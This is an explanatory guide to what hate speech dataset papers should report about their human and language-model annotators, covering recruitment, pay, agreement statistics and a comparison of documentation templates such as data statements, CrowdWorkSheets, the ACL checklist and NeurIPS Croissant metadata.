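# What hate speech dataset papers should report about their annotators

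## How people label hate speech data, and why readers need to know about them

A hate speech dataset is a collection of short texts, mostly social media posts, each with a label such as "hateful" or "not hateful". Researchers and companies use these datasets to train and test software that detects hate speech, and to study what people regard as hateful. The labels come from annotators, people who read the texts and assign a category to each. Some teams now give part of this job to a language model, called a model annotator.

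A hate speech label records someone's judgement, and people's judgements differ. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, had people in five English-speaking countries label the same 1,580 posts. The majority label was the same in all five countries for only 56.2% of the posts. Anyone who uses such a dataset relies on its annotators' judgements, and the paper that introduces the dataset is often the only place to find out who the annotators were and what they were trying to do.

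### From definition to release

Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, divides the work into seven decisions: what counts as hate, where the text comes from, which labels are available, what the instructions say, how the labelling is run, who does it, and how to combine the results. A team need not make them in a fixed order. Releasing the data is an eighth decision. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually large example of these decisions in practice. The project collected 1.6 million labels for 540,000 tweets, all posted within one 24-hour period in September 2022.

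They wanted to find out how well Twitter enforced its own rules, so they took their definition from the platform's policy. They defined hate as content that promotes or incites violence against a protected group, or directly attacks one. They classed abuse and profanity that did not target a protected group as "offensive", and the rest as "neutral". Other teams define hate differently. Bhandari's worked example, a dataset on hatred of sexual minorities, would exclude attacks on dominant groups from its definition.

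The team then needs posts to label, and hateful ones are rare. In Tonneau and colleagues' random samples, 0.29% of tweets were hateful on average across eight languages, or roughly one in 345. Most teams therefore search for posts that are likely to be hateful instead of sampling at random. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) reviewed 135 datasets in *Web(er) of Hate* and found that 73 used keywords or hashtags to select posts, 26 drew on pages or forums where hate seemed likely, and 25 followed particular users. Many combined these methods. Searching for slurs makes the annotators' job harder in one respect, because it returns many posts that contain a slur but may not be hateful.

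A dataset's annotator pool is everyone who labelled its data. Teams find annotators on crowdsourcing platforms, among students, or through targeted recruitment. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection covering African languages, trained native speakers because the usual crowdsourcing platforms had no annotators for those languages. Readers can't tell from a pool's size alone how much each annotator contributed. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) reports that in HateXplain, a crowdsourced dataset of posts from Twitter and Gab, one annotator contributed to the final label of 5,730 posts, about 28% of the total. Annotators also don't always label every item. Wang and colleagues counted 47 datasets in which the whole pool labelled each item and 29 in which only some of the pool did.

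Annotation guidelines are the written instructions, definitions and examples that annotators receive. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, introduced the names the field now uses for two different approaches that guidelines can take. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply one stated rule and set their own opinion aside. Tonneau and colleagues took this approach, asking annotators whether a tweet broke Twitter's policy, whatever they thought of the policy. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own judgement, and the differences between them count as data. A descriptive project might ask, "Do you find this post hateful?"

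Röttger and colleagues do not consider either approach superior, although their own experiment found far higher agreement under detailed rules. They criticize datasets that choose neither. If the guidelines give a vague definition and leave the rest to the annotators, the labels neither apply one rule consistently nor provide a usable survey of opinion.

Most teams collect several labels for each post, one from each annotator. They usually combine these individual labels into one aggregated label, most often by majority vote, which teams used for 48 of the datasets that Wang and colleagues reviewed. If a vote doesn't settle the label, or the team doesn't trust it to, the post goes to adjudication, where the annotators discuss it or an expert or another annotator decides. Wang and colleagues found that teams brought in additional annotators for 27 datasets, held meetings for eight, and discarded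 the disputed posts for nine. Discarding disputed posts makes a dataset tidier but removes many of its hardest cases.

Tonneau and colleagues combined several of these methods. Three annotators labelled each tweet independently, and the majority decided the label. When each annotator chose a different one of the three categories, they discussed the tweet until they reached a final label. The paper's first author then reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had marked as hateful and corrected the label where necessary.

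Finally, the team releases the posts with all individual labels, the posts with only aggregated labels, or a less complete dataset. Tonneau and colleagues published the tweet IDs and annotations without the text, in line with the platform's terms. Users with access to the platform can retrieve the tweets that are still online.

### Reliability and validity

Papers commonly support their labels by reporting inter-annotator agreement, which measures how often annotators give the same label to the same item, usually corrected for the agreement expected by chance. The correction matters most when one category dominates. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describe a case in which 95% of items belong to one category. Two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of the items, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse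 than chance. Coefficients such as kappa and alpha correct for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1.

On that scale, Tonneau and colleagues report 0.50 overall, ranging from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. Published figures for hate speech vary widely. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites one dataset at 0.19 and another at 0.982, and notes that complex labelling schemes typically score lower than a plain yes or no. Part of the variation therefore reflects the labelling task rather than how carefully anyone worked.

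Agreement is evidence of reliability, meaning that the procedure gives consistent results. Validity is separate, and means that the labels measure what the user needs them to measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, quote a short version of the distinction, in which the question for reliability is "can it be repeated?" and the question for validity is "is it right?" According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), random errors damage reliability and systematic errors damage validity. Majority voting helps with random errors, but does nothing if all the annotators lean the same way. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as necessary for validity but warn that it doesn't guarantee it, since two witnesses may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

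Suppose a team instructs annotators to mark as hateful every post that contains a word from a list of anti-gay slurs. The rule takes almost no judgement to apply, so three annotators will agree on nearly every post, and the paper can report an agreement coefficient close to 1. But some gay and transgender people use those words about themselves and their friends without contempt, which linguists call reclamation, and under this rule their posts are labelled hateful too. Readers can't detect this problem from the agreement coefficient. If a platform that forbids attacks on protected groups trains its software on this dataset, it will remove posts that its own policy allows, often posts by the people the policy protects.

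One remedy is to recruit annotators who are familiar with non-derogatory uses of slurs. For *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) built a dataset from 109 sentence templates showing such uses and recruited six transgender and non-binary annotators to judge the results. Each post received two judgements of harm, one assuming that its author belonged to the group the slur names and one assuming that the author did not.

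Annotators who belong to the targeted group can still disagree about a label. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators about posts containing slurs against their own communities, with 100 posts for each of three slurs. Agreement within each community was very low, with alpha at 0.06, 0.15 and 0.21. Only 21 people completed the task, the researchers deliberately gave them no training, and many posts contained few clues about who was speaking or why. The same people might have agreed more under stricter instructions. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that one or two members of a community can speak for it. A paper that mentions "in-group annotators" without saying how many there were, or how far they agreed, leaves out much of what a reader needs.

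### An invented dataset

In an invented example, a dataset contains 6,000 posts, most of them about one minority group. Each post receives three individual labels from a pool of 12 annotators, which makes 18,000 labels, or 1,500 per annotator. Three of the annotators belong to that minority group.

Those three people supply 4,500 of the labels, a quarter of the total, but their influence on the aggregated labels depends on who labeled which posts. If the team assigns posts at random, about 38% of them (some 2,290) get no annotator from the targeted group. Another 49% get exactly one, whom the other two annotators can overrule by majority vote if they agree with each other. Only about 13% (roughly 760) get two or three annotators from the group, enough to decide the label among themselves. If a paper accurately reports that a quarter of its annotators came from the targeted group, readers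 could easily overestimate the group's influence on the labels.

### What different users need to know

An engineer who trains a moderation classifier, the software that flags posts for removal or review, wants one rule applied consistently. For that engineer, the most important facts are the full guidelines, whether annotators had to follow them or could use their own judgment, how the team trained them, and who settled disputes. If the 12 people in the invented dataset each relied on personal opinion, a classifier trained on the majority labels would learn a blend of their views that nobody chose. Adjudication can matter as much. In Tonneau and colleagues' data, the first author checked every tweet with a hateful label, so a classifier trained on the "hate" category would learn, to a considerable extent, one researcher's reading of Twitter's policy. The review probably makes the category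 more consistent, but the classifier would also learn any systematic misreading by the reviewer. Users can take this into account only because the paper describes the review.

A classifier's test score measures how often it matches the annotators' labels. Tonneau and colleagues ran existing classifiers on their tweets, together with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model that newer ones have since replaced. None could catch most of the hate without also flagging a great deal of harmless material. How far the software is to blame depends on how reliable the labels are. The annotators were native or near-native speakers with previous experience, which is a reason to trust their labels, but their agreement of only 0.42 on the English sample is some reason to doubt them. Anyone testing a classifier therefore needs to know the annotators' language and regional background, and the agreement figures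 for each language or type of post. It also helps to know whether the same people labelled the training data, because a classifier that has learned their habits will score well on test data they also labelled.

A researcher studying public opinion is studying the annotators themselves, and so needs their individual labels, their relevant characteristics, and enough detail about recruitment to judge which population they might represent. More than half of the datasets that Wang and colleagues reviewed came with no annotator demographics, so they can't be used for this purpose. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion on a single post requires dozens of annotators, if not hundreds, and the invented dataset has three. Lee and colleagues gathered 25 labels per post from a pool of 1,061 people, which is enough to compare countries, although only five people per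 country labeled each post. *Who and What?* (2026) draws on four suitable English datasets of hateful, toxic or offensive language, which provide individual labels along with annotator characteristics such as gender, age and, in some of them, politics or country of residence.

A newer use of hate speech data is testing the safety behaviour of language models. Developers and outside evaluators check, among other things, whether a model recognises hateful text and leaves harmless text alone. The choice of annotators can change how well a model appears to perform. When Lee and colleagues compared language models with labels from five countries, the models tended to match those from Australia, Britain and the United States better than those from Singapore and South Africa. An evaluator with only American labels would have missed the weaker results. Dorn and colleagues tested five models against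 labels from transgender and non-binary annotators, and the models did worst on posts that showed signs of coming from a member of the targeted group. The best F1 score on those posts was 0.24, on a scale from 0 to 1 that drops with both false alarms and misses. Annotators unfamiliar with reclaimed slurs might have labelled many of the wrongly flagged posts as hateful, and the models' false alarms would then have counted as correct answers.

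People evaluating language models need to know the annotators' countries, their relation to the targeted groups, and whether they had any information about who wrote each post. Evaluators also need to know whether a model produced any of the labels, because an evaluated model will score higher if it makes the same mistakes as the labeling model.

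## Choosing a documentation template

Several groups have written templates for describing datasets, and each covers a different part of what readers need to know about annotators. Most are voluntary, but the main computational linguistics conferences require a checklist, and NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, requires authors to complete a metadata form when they submit a new dataset.

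### Data statements

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed the data statement, a structured description of a language dataset. Bender and Friedman drew on psychology and medicine, where researchers routinely describe the people they study. One entry covers the annotators and the people who wrote the annotation guidelines. It gives their age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status, and training in linguistics or another relevant discipline. A separate entry describes the people who wrote the texts.

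One of Bender and Friedman's two worked examples is Waseem and Hovy's hate speech dataset, in which crowdworkers and experts labeled about 19,000 English tweets. Bender and Friedman could report only the country of residence for the 1,065 crowdworkers, but they report far more about the 16 experts, who were recruited for their understanding of intersectional feminism. The experts were 13 women and three men, aged 20 to 40. Twelve listed only Danish as their native language, and just one listed English. About 23% of the tweets were reactions to an Australian television show. Readers can infer that the experts knew a lot about racism and sexism but may have missed some Australian slang.

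The example omits pay, instructions and agreement because the 2018 template has no items for them. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) set out the third and current version, which covers these and more, in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*. The annotator entry in this version includes the number of annotators, their proficiency in the language of the data, and any relevant training. Elsewhere in the statement, authors link to the guidelines, report agreement, and describe how they obtained consent and set pay. They also give the annotation dates and state whether annotators reported their own demographics or the team estimated them.

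Version 3 still has no item for how the team found its annotators or settled disagreements. Its advice on automatic labelling is also out of date. Authors are supposed to describe, as far as possible, the demographics behind the labelling system's training data, but if that system is a commercial language model, hardly anyone outside the company that built it could do so.

### Datasheets and dataset cards

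Gebru and colleagues first circulated *Datasheets for Datasets* in 2018 and revised it in 2021. They modelled their template on the datasheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. Its questions range from why a dataset was built to how it will be maintained after release. As Bender and Friedman point out, datasheets have to fit every kind of machine learning data, so their categories are more general than those of a data statement.

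The template covers annotators only briefly. Authors describe any labelling and state who took part in collecting the data, such as students or crowdworkers, and how they were paid. The template has no questions about annotators' demographics, language, training or disagreements. Most of its questions about people concern those who appear in the data.

A dataset card is the page that Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing datasets and models, displays with each dataset. The standard template has an optional annotation section with two headings, one for the annotation process, including the guidelines and agreement statistics, and one for who the annotators were. Authors can fill either heading with a single sentence or delete both. The card still matters because many users will see it before they see the paper.

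### CrowdWorkSheets

*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) is a template specifically for crowdsourced annotation. The paper argues that crowdworkers are not interchangeable and that the choice of workers, platform and pay can affect the labels. The template's 25 questions follow the stages of a project.

Authors first explain which parts of the task are subjective, what they assumed about annotators, and how they tested the wording of the instructions. They provide the exact instructions and state whether annotators knew about any risks beforehand. Next, they report which perspectives they sought out or screened out, whether they selected people by demographic characteristics, and whether the pool includes the communities that a model trained on the data would affect. They then name the platform, explain why they chose it, and report how annotators could contact them and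 what they paid.

Later questions cover how the team checked quality, whether it studied patterns of disagreement, and how individual labels relate to the released ones. The last group deals with the dataset's future, including whether the labels may go out of date and whether annotators can withdraw their data.

Díaz and colleagues fill in the template for an invented dataset of 20,000 tweets, which annotators rate for toxicity. The invented team recruits people who have experienced online harassment and tells them to give their own judgement, which makes this descriptive annotation. But it drops anyone who fails to mark several plainly toxic tweets as toxic. This screening removes people partly because of their opinions, so the labels can't show the full range of opinion among the platform's workers. Readers who saw only the pool's age and gender figures would not know this.

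CrowdWorkSheets has no questions about some basic facts: how many annotators took part, how many labelled each post, how well they knew the language, and how the team trained them.

### The ACL checklist

ACL Rolling Review runs peer review for the main conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Authors complete a checklist when they submit a paper, and section D applies to anyone who used human annotators. According to ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist*, authors should report:

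- D1: the full text of the instructions, including any warning about risks such as offensive content
- D2: how they recruited and paid annotators, and whether the pay was adequate given, for example, where the annotators live
- D3: whether and how they obtained consent from the people whose data they use
- D4: whether an ethics board approved the project or exempted it
- D5: the basic demographic and geographic characteristics of the annotators

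The section has no item for training, the number of annotators, agreement or adjudication.

Item D5 is also confusing because the question is about annotators, but the guidance under it calls for a data statement on the "author population that is the source of the data". In a hate speech dataset, those are the people who wrote the posts. A team could follow the guidance exactly, describe the Twitter users, and answer "Yes" without mentioning its annotators. Teams can avoid this by describing the two groups separately, as they would in a data statement.

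For each question, authors answer "Yes" and say which section of the paper has the information, or answer "No" and give a reason or the missing information. A "No" is not in itself grounds for rejection. For example, a team with four annotators from a small community could answer "No" to D5 and explain that the details might identify the annotators. But if authors systematically fail to give sections or reasons, ACL Rolling Review rejects the paper without review. Incorrect or misleading answers can have the same result.

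Readers can now check the answers on the Responsible NLP Checklist too. ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that completed checklists would appear with accepted papers, starting with EMNLP 2025 and continuing at later ACL conferences. The checklist doesn't count towards the page limit.

### NeurIPS and machine-readable metadata

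Authors who submit a new dataset to the Evaluations and Datasets track at NeurIPS must attach a description in Croissant, a machine-readable format. The industry consortium MLCommons maintains Croissant and published version 1.1 in January 2026. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) introduced an extension, Croissant-RAI, that adds fields on topics such as bias and annotation. In 2026 the conference also began to require some of these fields. The track's chairs, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), say in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that they worked with the Croissant team to choose a minimal set.

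That set has eight fields, and none is specifically for annotator demographics. The NeurIPS hosting guidelines place annotation in a general field for the activities that produced the dataset. Authors use it to describe the labelling scheme, instructions and quality control, along with agreement scores "where available" and the people, models and platforms involved. Leaving out the required information may be grounds for rejection. An earlier version of the guidelines listed 20 Croissant fields, including separate ones for annotator demographics, annotations per item and machine annotation tools.

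The online form for completing the metadata, NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, restores some of this detail. It includes prompts for annotators' language background and location and, for crowdworkers, the platform, screening criteria and pay. If a model labelled the posts first and people reviewed its labels, authors should describe how the two interacted.

The Open Data Institute reports that over 800,000 Hugging Face datasets have Croissant metadata. But this is poor evidence that their annotators are well documented, because hosting platforms automatically fill in only the core fields. Authors have to add the responsible-AI fields themselves.

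### A minimum list

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined how papers at ACL conferences report annotation and drew up a shorter list. They recommend that authors report the following for every annotation task:

- how they recruited annotators
- the number of annotators, the number of items, and the number of annotators per item
- annotators' training, language proficiency and expertise
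- pay
- quality control
- where to find the annotation guidelines

The words "every annotation task" matter when a paper describes more than one. If students label posts as hateful or not, and crowdworkers then mark which group each hateful post targets, the authors should give the whole list for each task.

For subjective tasks, including hate speech annotation, Kunilovskaya and colleagues add relevant background on annotators, such as age, gender, country of residence, country of origin and political orientation. These are only examples, but they omit race, religion and sexual orientation, which matter for hate speech, and the more direct question of whether annotators belong to the groups that the posts target. Kunilovskaya and colleagues do caution that authors shouldn't feel pressed to collect sensitive data when doing so is unnecessary or unsafe.

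They also call for equivalent standards for models used as annotators. Authors would report the exact model and version, the prompts and decision rules, the sampling settings, and how they handled context and validated the output.

The table compares this list with the templates. "Release" covers anything about how others may obtain or use the data.

| Template | Recruitment | Pay | Training | Guidelines | Demographics | Disagreement | Release |
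|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data statement, 2018 | No | No | Relevant discipline | No | Yes | No | No |
| Data statement, version 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Link | Yes | Agreement figures | Access and licence |
| Datasheet | Type of worker | Yes | No | No | No | No | Access and licence |
| CrowdWorkSheets | Yes | Yes | No | Exact instructions | Pool totals | Yes | Limits on use, updates, withdrawal |
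| Hugging Face card | Free text | No | No | Yes | Free text | Agreement figures | Licence |
| ACL checklist | Yes | Yes | No | Full text | Yes | No | Licence and terms |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Platform and screening | Yes, for crowdwork | No | Instructions | Language and location | Agreement figures, if available | Public dataset required |
| Kunilovskaya and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | For subjective tasks | Under quality control | No |

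None of the templates includes a direct question about whether users will get the individual labels. CrowdWorkSheets comes closest, with a question about how annotators' responses relate to the released labels.

### What the law requires

Few legal duties apply to the annotator section of a research paper. The European Union's AI Act, which takes effect in stages, requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to document their training data, including its origin and, where relevant, the labelling procedures. But the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't name content moderation, and this documentation is for regulators, not the public. Data protection law is more likely to limit what a team records. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats information about an identifiable person's ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation as a special category,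 which a team may process only under certain conditions, such as explicit consent. Age and gender aren't in this category. A European team that follows Kunilovskaya and colleagues' advice on political orientation therefore needs a legal basis before it asks annotators about it. Some countries also require ethics review for research with human participants.

### Objections to templates

Bender and Friedman estimate that writing a data statement takes two to three hours once the information has been collected, although the estimate rests on just two examples, both prepared with help from people who had built the datasets. Collecting the information takes longer, and asking about annotators' backgrounds may require ethics approval that the project could otherwise have skipped. Asking is easiest during recruitment. Later, the information may be impossible to get. For 1,065 crowdworkers, Bender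 and Friedman could find only a country.

They also imagined a conference making a strict template compulsory. In their scenario, the conference accepts fewer papers from under-represented regions because it rejects those with incomplete statements, while other researchers stop building datasets and reuse old ones whose statements they can copy. The ACL checklist avoids much of this danger by letting authors answer "No" if they explain why. McMillan-Major and Bender likewise tell authors to state what they don't know and document the rest. The NeurIPS rules are closer to the scenario because they combine standard fields with a threat of rejection.

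A more serious problem is that a team can answer "Yes" to D5 and point to a sentence like "our annotators were university students", from which readers learn very little. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement in reporting after the ACL checklist was introduced in 2022. Publishing the checklist answers should help, but only if people read them.

*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) proposes automated ratings of dataset documentation. Its scheme records who annotated the data, whether they had instructions and examples, and where the paper gives this information. The scheme could catch missing details, but its categories are too coarse for hate speech. "Expert" covers both subject specialists and people from the task's target demographic. A law professor with no connection to the transgender community and a transgender annotator without legal training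 would both count as experts, though they might read a reclaimed slur differently.

The templates are also too general for hate speech. None has an item for whether annotators applied a stated rule or gave their own judgement, or for how many posts about a group had an annotator from that group. Readers can't work out that number from the group's share of the annotator pool alone. CrowdWorkSheets has related questions on subjectivity and affected communities, but a team could answer both without giving either fact. A team would do better to add two lines to a template than to go without one. Data statements have an "Other" entry for such additions.

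### Which template to use

For most new hate speech datasets, the best starting point is a version 3 data statement, supplemented with the CrowdWorkSheets questions on selecting annotators and analysing disagreement. The data statement covers language and demographics better than CrowdWorkSheets does, and the added questions fill many of its gaps. Authors can then check the result against Kunilovskaya and colleagues' list so that they don't forget to report the number of annotators per item.

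Some projects need a different emphasis. If a small trained team applies a platform's policy, as in Tonneau and colleagues' study of Twitter, many of the CrowdWorkSheets questions about annotation platforms are irrelevant, and the paper should concentrate on training, guidelines and adjudication. A project that collects opinions from a large crowd should complete CrowdWorkSheets in full and add the number of annotators and their language proficiency. Datasheets suit collections that combine text with images or video, such as hateful memes, if the authors add a section on annotators. For an older dataset, a data statement is worth writing even if many entries read "unknown". When a model supplied the labels, Kunilovskaya and colleagues' model details should replace the demographic items, and the paper should still describe any people who checked the labels.

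The ACL checklist and the NeurIPS metadata are required for submission, but neither is detailed enough to be a dataset's only documentation. Authors can write one full description and refer to it in both. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend keeping the main copy with the dataset, where the team can update it, and putting another copy in the paper's appendix. On Hugging Face, the dataset card can briefly summarize who the annotators were and what they were told to do, with a link to the full version.

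## Reporting who or what produced the labels: recruitment, pay and language models

A team should begin its account of the annotators with how it found them, whichever template it uses. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers usually report recruitment but often leave out pay. A full recruitment record also covers screening, the dates, how many people left and how many labels each person produced, since each of these can reveal a different error.

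### Where annotators come from

Each crowdsourcing platform has its own workforce. Lee and colleagues hired annotators through Prolific in Australia, Britain and South Africa, Amazon Mechanical Turk in the United States, and Tictag in Singapore. Some of the difference between their American and British labels could therefore come from differences between Mechanical Turk and Prolific workers. Readers can take this into account only because the paper names the platform used in each country.

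Students are easy to recruit and tend to be alike in age and education. For *Towards Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (2023), ten law students in their early to mid twenties applied legal definitions of hate speech. They received either course credit or the local minimum wage, depending on the batch, which could explain any differences in labels between batches. Teams should say whether the students' own teacher recruited them, since students may find it hard to refuse a teacher.

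That paper also calls its law students experts. According to *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025), the type of expertise varies between hate speech datasets. Activists know the abuse aimed at the groups they work with but may be less familiar with abuse aimed at others. Professional moderators have seen many hard cases but may apply the rules of a platform they used to work for. A paper should therefore state what kind of expertise each expert has.

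Some papers use their own authors as expert annotators. *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen, 2025) compares crowdworkers with three experts, who are the paper's authors. Authors know their guidelines better than anyone, but they also know what they hope to find. They may agree with each other because of long discussions that no other annotator took part in, so their agreement is a poor guide to how well outsiders could apply the guidelines.

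### Screening, drop-outs and dates

Eligibility rules and entry tests determine whose judgements can appear in the data. For *Latent Hatred* (2021), a dataset of indirectly expressed hate, Mechanical Turk workers had to score at least 90% on a five-question check, which meant answering every question correctly. Such a test removes people who misunderstand the definition but, like the screening in Díaz and colleagues' invented example, may also remove people for their opinions. Readers need the pass mark, and preferably the questions, to judge which happened.

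Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) give an unusually complete record of their annotators in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*. They studied hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments, recruited eight proficient German speakers through Prolific and kept six. One of the two they rejected had failed one of three attention checks, which are items that tell annotators which answer to select. The pass mark was 80%, so one failure was enough for rejection.

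The other rejected annotator passed the attention checks but rarely agreed with the rest about whether a comment portrayed immigrants negatively (average kappa 0.13). Removing someone who disagrees raises the agreement among those who remain, which affects how to interpret the published alpha of 0.43 for the main round. The exclusion is defensible because the annotators were supposed to apply a stated rule, but in a descriptive project it would have removed an opinion that the dataset was meant to record.

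Papers should also report how many people applied, how many the team rejected and how many dropped out. Dropouts matter more for hate speech than for most labelling tasks because the people most upset by the posts may leave first. If those who leave are mainly members of the targeted group, the final pool will be less sensitive to the abuse than the original one, and readers can't detect this from the final number of annotators alone.

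Knowing when posts were written and labeled helps readers judge how well annotators could have understood them. Slogans and coded insults change meaning with the news, so an annotator who reads a post two years later may miss what its first readers understood. The labeling date also shows whether annotators could have had a chatbot do the work. This is hardly a concern for labels from 2019, but it is for any crowdsourced labels collected since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

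### How many labels each person gave

In the main round of the TikTok study, each of the six annotators labelled about 1,100 comments. The 3,800 comments meant for training classifiers received only one label each (about 630 per annotator), so other annotators could not outvote a label. One annotator marked 37% of the comments in the main round as anti-immigrant, while three others marked 16% or 17%. About a sixth of the training labels therefore come from someone who marked comments as anti-immigrant more than twice as often as those three annotators did.

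The difference also depended on the topic. The same annotator marked 65% of comments about welfare and economic competition as anti-immigrant, while the others marked 18% to 33%. A classifier could learn from these labels that complaints about welfare are often hateful. Hakimi and colleagues report the rates for each annotator, so users can check for this and correct it if necessary.

### Do experts and crowdworkers give the same labels?

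*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* warns that using crowdworkers without expertise can make labels less reliable. In two later comparisons, individual crowdworkers were inconsistent, but their majority vote came fairly close to expert labels.

Barbarestani and colleagues asked annotators whether each comment in conversations from banned Reddit forums targeted a person or group. Kappa was 0.58 among the three experts and 0.36 among the five crowdworkers. But the crowdworkers' majority label agreed with the experts' final label at 0.58, about as well as the experts had agreed with each other. The comparison covers only 39 conversations.

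In the TikTok study, an outside expert relabelled 120 comments without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3% of the comments overall, 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous and 71.8% of those where it was split. This is good evidence for the 1,200 evaluation comments, which had three or more labels each, but not for the 3,800 training comments, where there was no majority to offset one annotator's habits.

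A mismatch between crowd and expert labels does not prove that the crowd is wrong. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), a study of misogynistic tweets, cautions that expert labels of hate speech are not the same as ground truth. Two of its authors labelled the tweets that served as the standard for crowdworkers. Anyone reporting such a comparison should say who the experts were, how many posts they labelled, whether they had seen the crowd's labels, and in which direction the two sets of labels differed.

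### Pay

If a paper reports only the pay per label, readers can't work out the hourly pay, which also depends on how long each label takes. Suppose the team behind the invented dataset pays 5 cents for each of its 18,000 labels, or $900 in total. At 20 seconds per label, the work takes 100 hours and pays $9 an hour. At 40 seconds per label, it takes 200 hours and pays $4.50 an hour.

Pay matters for label quality as well as fairness. Annotators who are paid a fixed amount per label earn less per hour when they take time to think about ambiguous posts. Papers should therefore report the hourly rate, the measured time per label, and where the annotators live.

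An hourly rate based on estimated working time may differ from what annotators actually earned. Hakimi and colleagues paid £9 an hour and budgeted three hours per person for the main round. Each person labelled about 1,100 comments, which left just under ten seconds to answer two questions about each. The pilot had allowed 18 seconds per comment. Anyone who kept to that pace in the main round would have needed about five and a half hours and earned less than £5 an hour, though ten seconds may have been enough because the comments were short and the annotators had practised. Median completion times, which platforms such as Prolific record, would show what a typical annotator earned per hour.

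Reporting of pay used to be much worse. In *Beyond Fair Pay*, Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021) searched the papers of three leading language technology conferences from 2015 to 2020 and found 703 that used crowdworkers. Only 122, or 17%, mentioned payment, although the share rose from 7% in 2015 to 23% in 2020. Many of those gave the cost per task or the total cost of the dataset, which isn't enough to work out an hourly wage.

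### Consent, ethics review and distress

Of the same 703 papers, 14 mentioned an ethics review. One reason so few did is the belief that annotators are workers rather than research subjects. Under the US rules, people are research subjects if researchers obtain and use information about them by interacting with them, or handle private information that identifies them. Shmueli and colleagues consider some labelling tasks a grey area. Hate speech labelling is one of their examples, because people's labels can indicate their politics.

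A paper should name the board that reviewed the project and say whether the board approved or exempted it. It should also say what annotators consented to, because later users need to know whether people who agreed to label posts also agreed to the publication of their individual labels.

Reading hateful posts for hours can harm annotators. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* noted in 2021 that research on hate speech datasets had largely ignored this risk. In the TikTok study, annotators learned what the comments were like before they accepted the task, and could pause or withdraw without penalty. Other precautions include a daily limit on labelling time and access to support. Papers should report which of these precautions the team took and how many people withdrew. Knowing the daily limit also helps readers judge the labels, since someone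 who has read abuse all day may stop noticing the milder kinds.

### Language models that label alone

Using models as annotators spares people this exposure and costs little. Hakimi and colleagues had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, label 25,974 comments for $28. They trained classifiers on either the model's labels or the 3,800 human ones and tested them against the crowd's majority labels. The classifier trained on GPT-5.2's labels did better with three of the four underlying language models they tried. In the clearest case, its macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two categories) was 0.771, against 0.726 for the classifier trained on human labels.

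They put the model's cost at roughly a tenth of the cost of human labelling. This probably overstates the saving, because they divided the human cost by the number of comments, and many comments had three or six labels. Dividing by all 8,150 human labels gives about 5 cents per label, so the 3,800 training labels cost about $194 rather than $316. The model still cost about a seventh as much, and it labelled nearly seven times as many comments.

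The number of comments marked as anti-immigrant depended on the prompt and the model, details that papers often omit. GPT-5.2 marked 5,651 comments when given two separate questions, whether the comment referred to immigrants and whether it portrayed them negatively. It marked 7,847 when given a single overall question and a broader definition. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, marked 7,961 with the two-question prompt. The outside expert disagreed with Qwen3.5 on 29 of the 120 comments, and in 26 of those cases the model labelled the comment hostile and the expert did not.

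Other experiments also find that models label too many texts as hateful. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compared GPT-5 mini's labels with existing human labels for 7,838 texts and found that they matched in 86.4% of cases. The model labelled 748 texts as hateful that humans had labelled non-hateful, and only 270 texts as non-hateful that humans had labelled hateful.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, measured this tendency more carefully. They gave nine models the ten-question survey from Measuring Hate Speech, a corpus in which people rated comments on matters such as insult, dehumanisation and violence. Their statistical model separates the strictness of a rater from the content of the comment:

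log(odds of a rating over the next lower one) = θ − δ − α − τ

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard it is for a comment to score highly on the question, α is how reluctant the rater is to see hate, and τ is the threshold for that particular rating. All nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had a lower α than the median human, so they flagged the same comments more readily. In a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more reluctant to flag (correlation 0.52), so the newest models may be closer to human raters.

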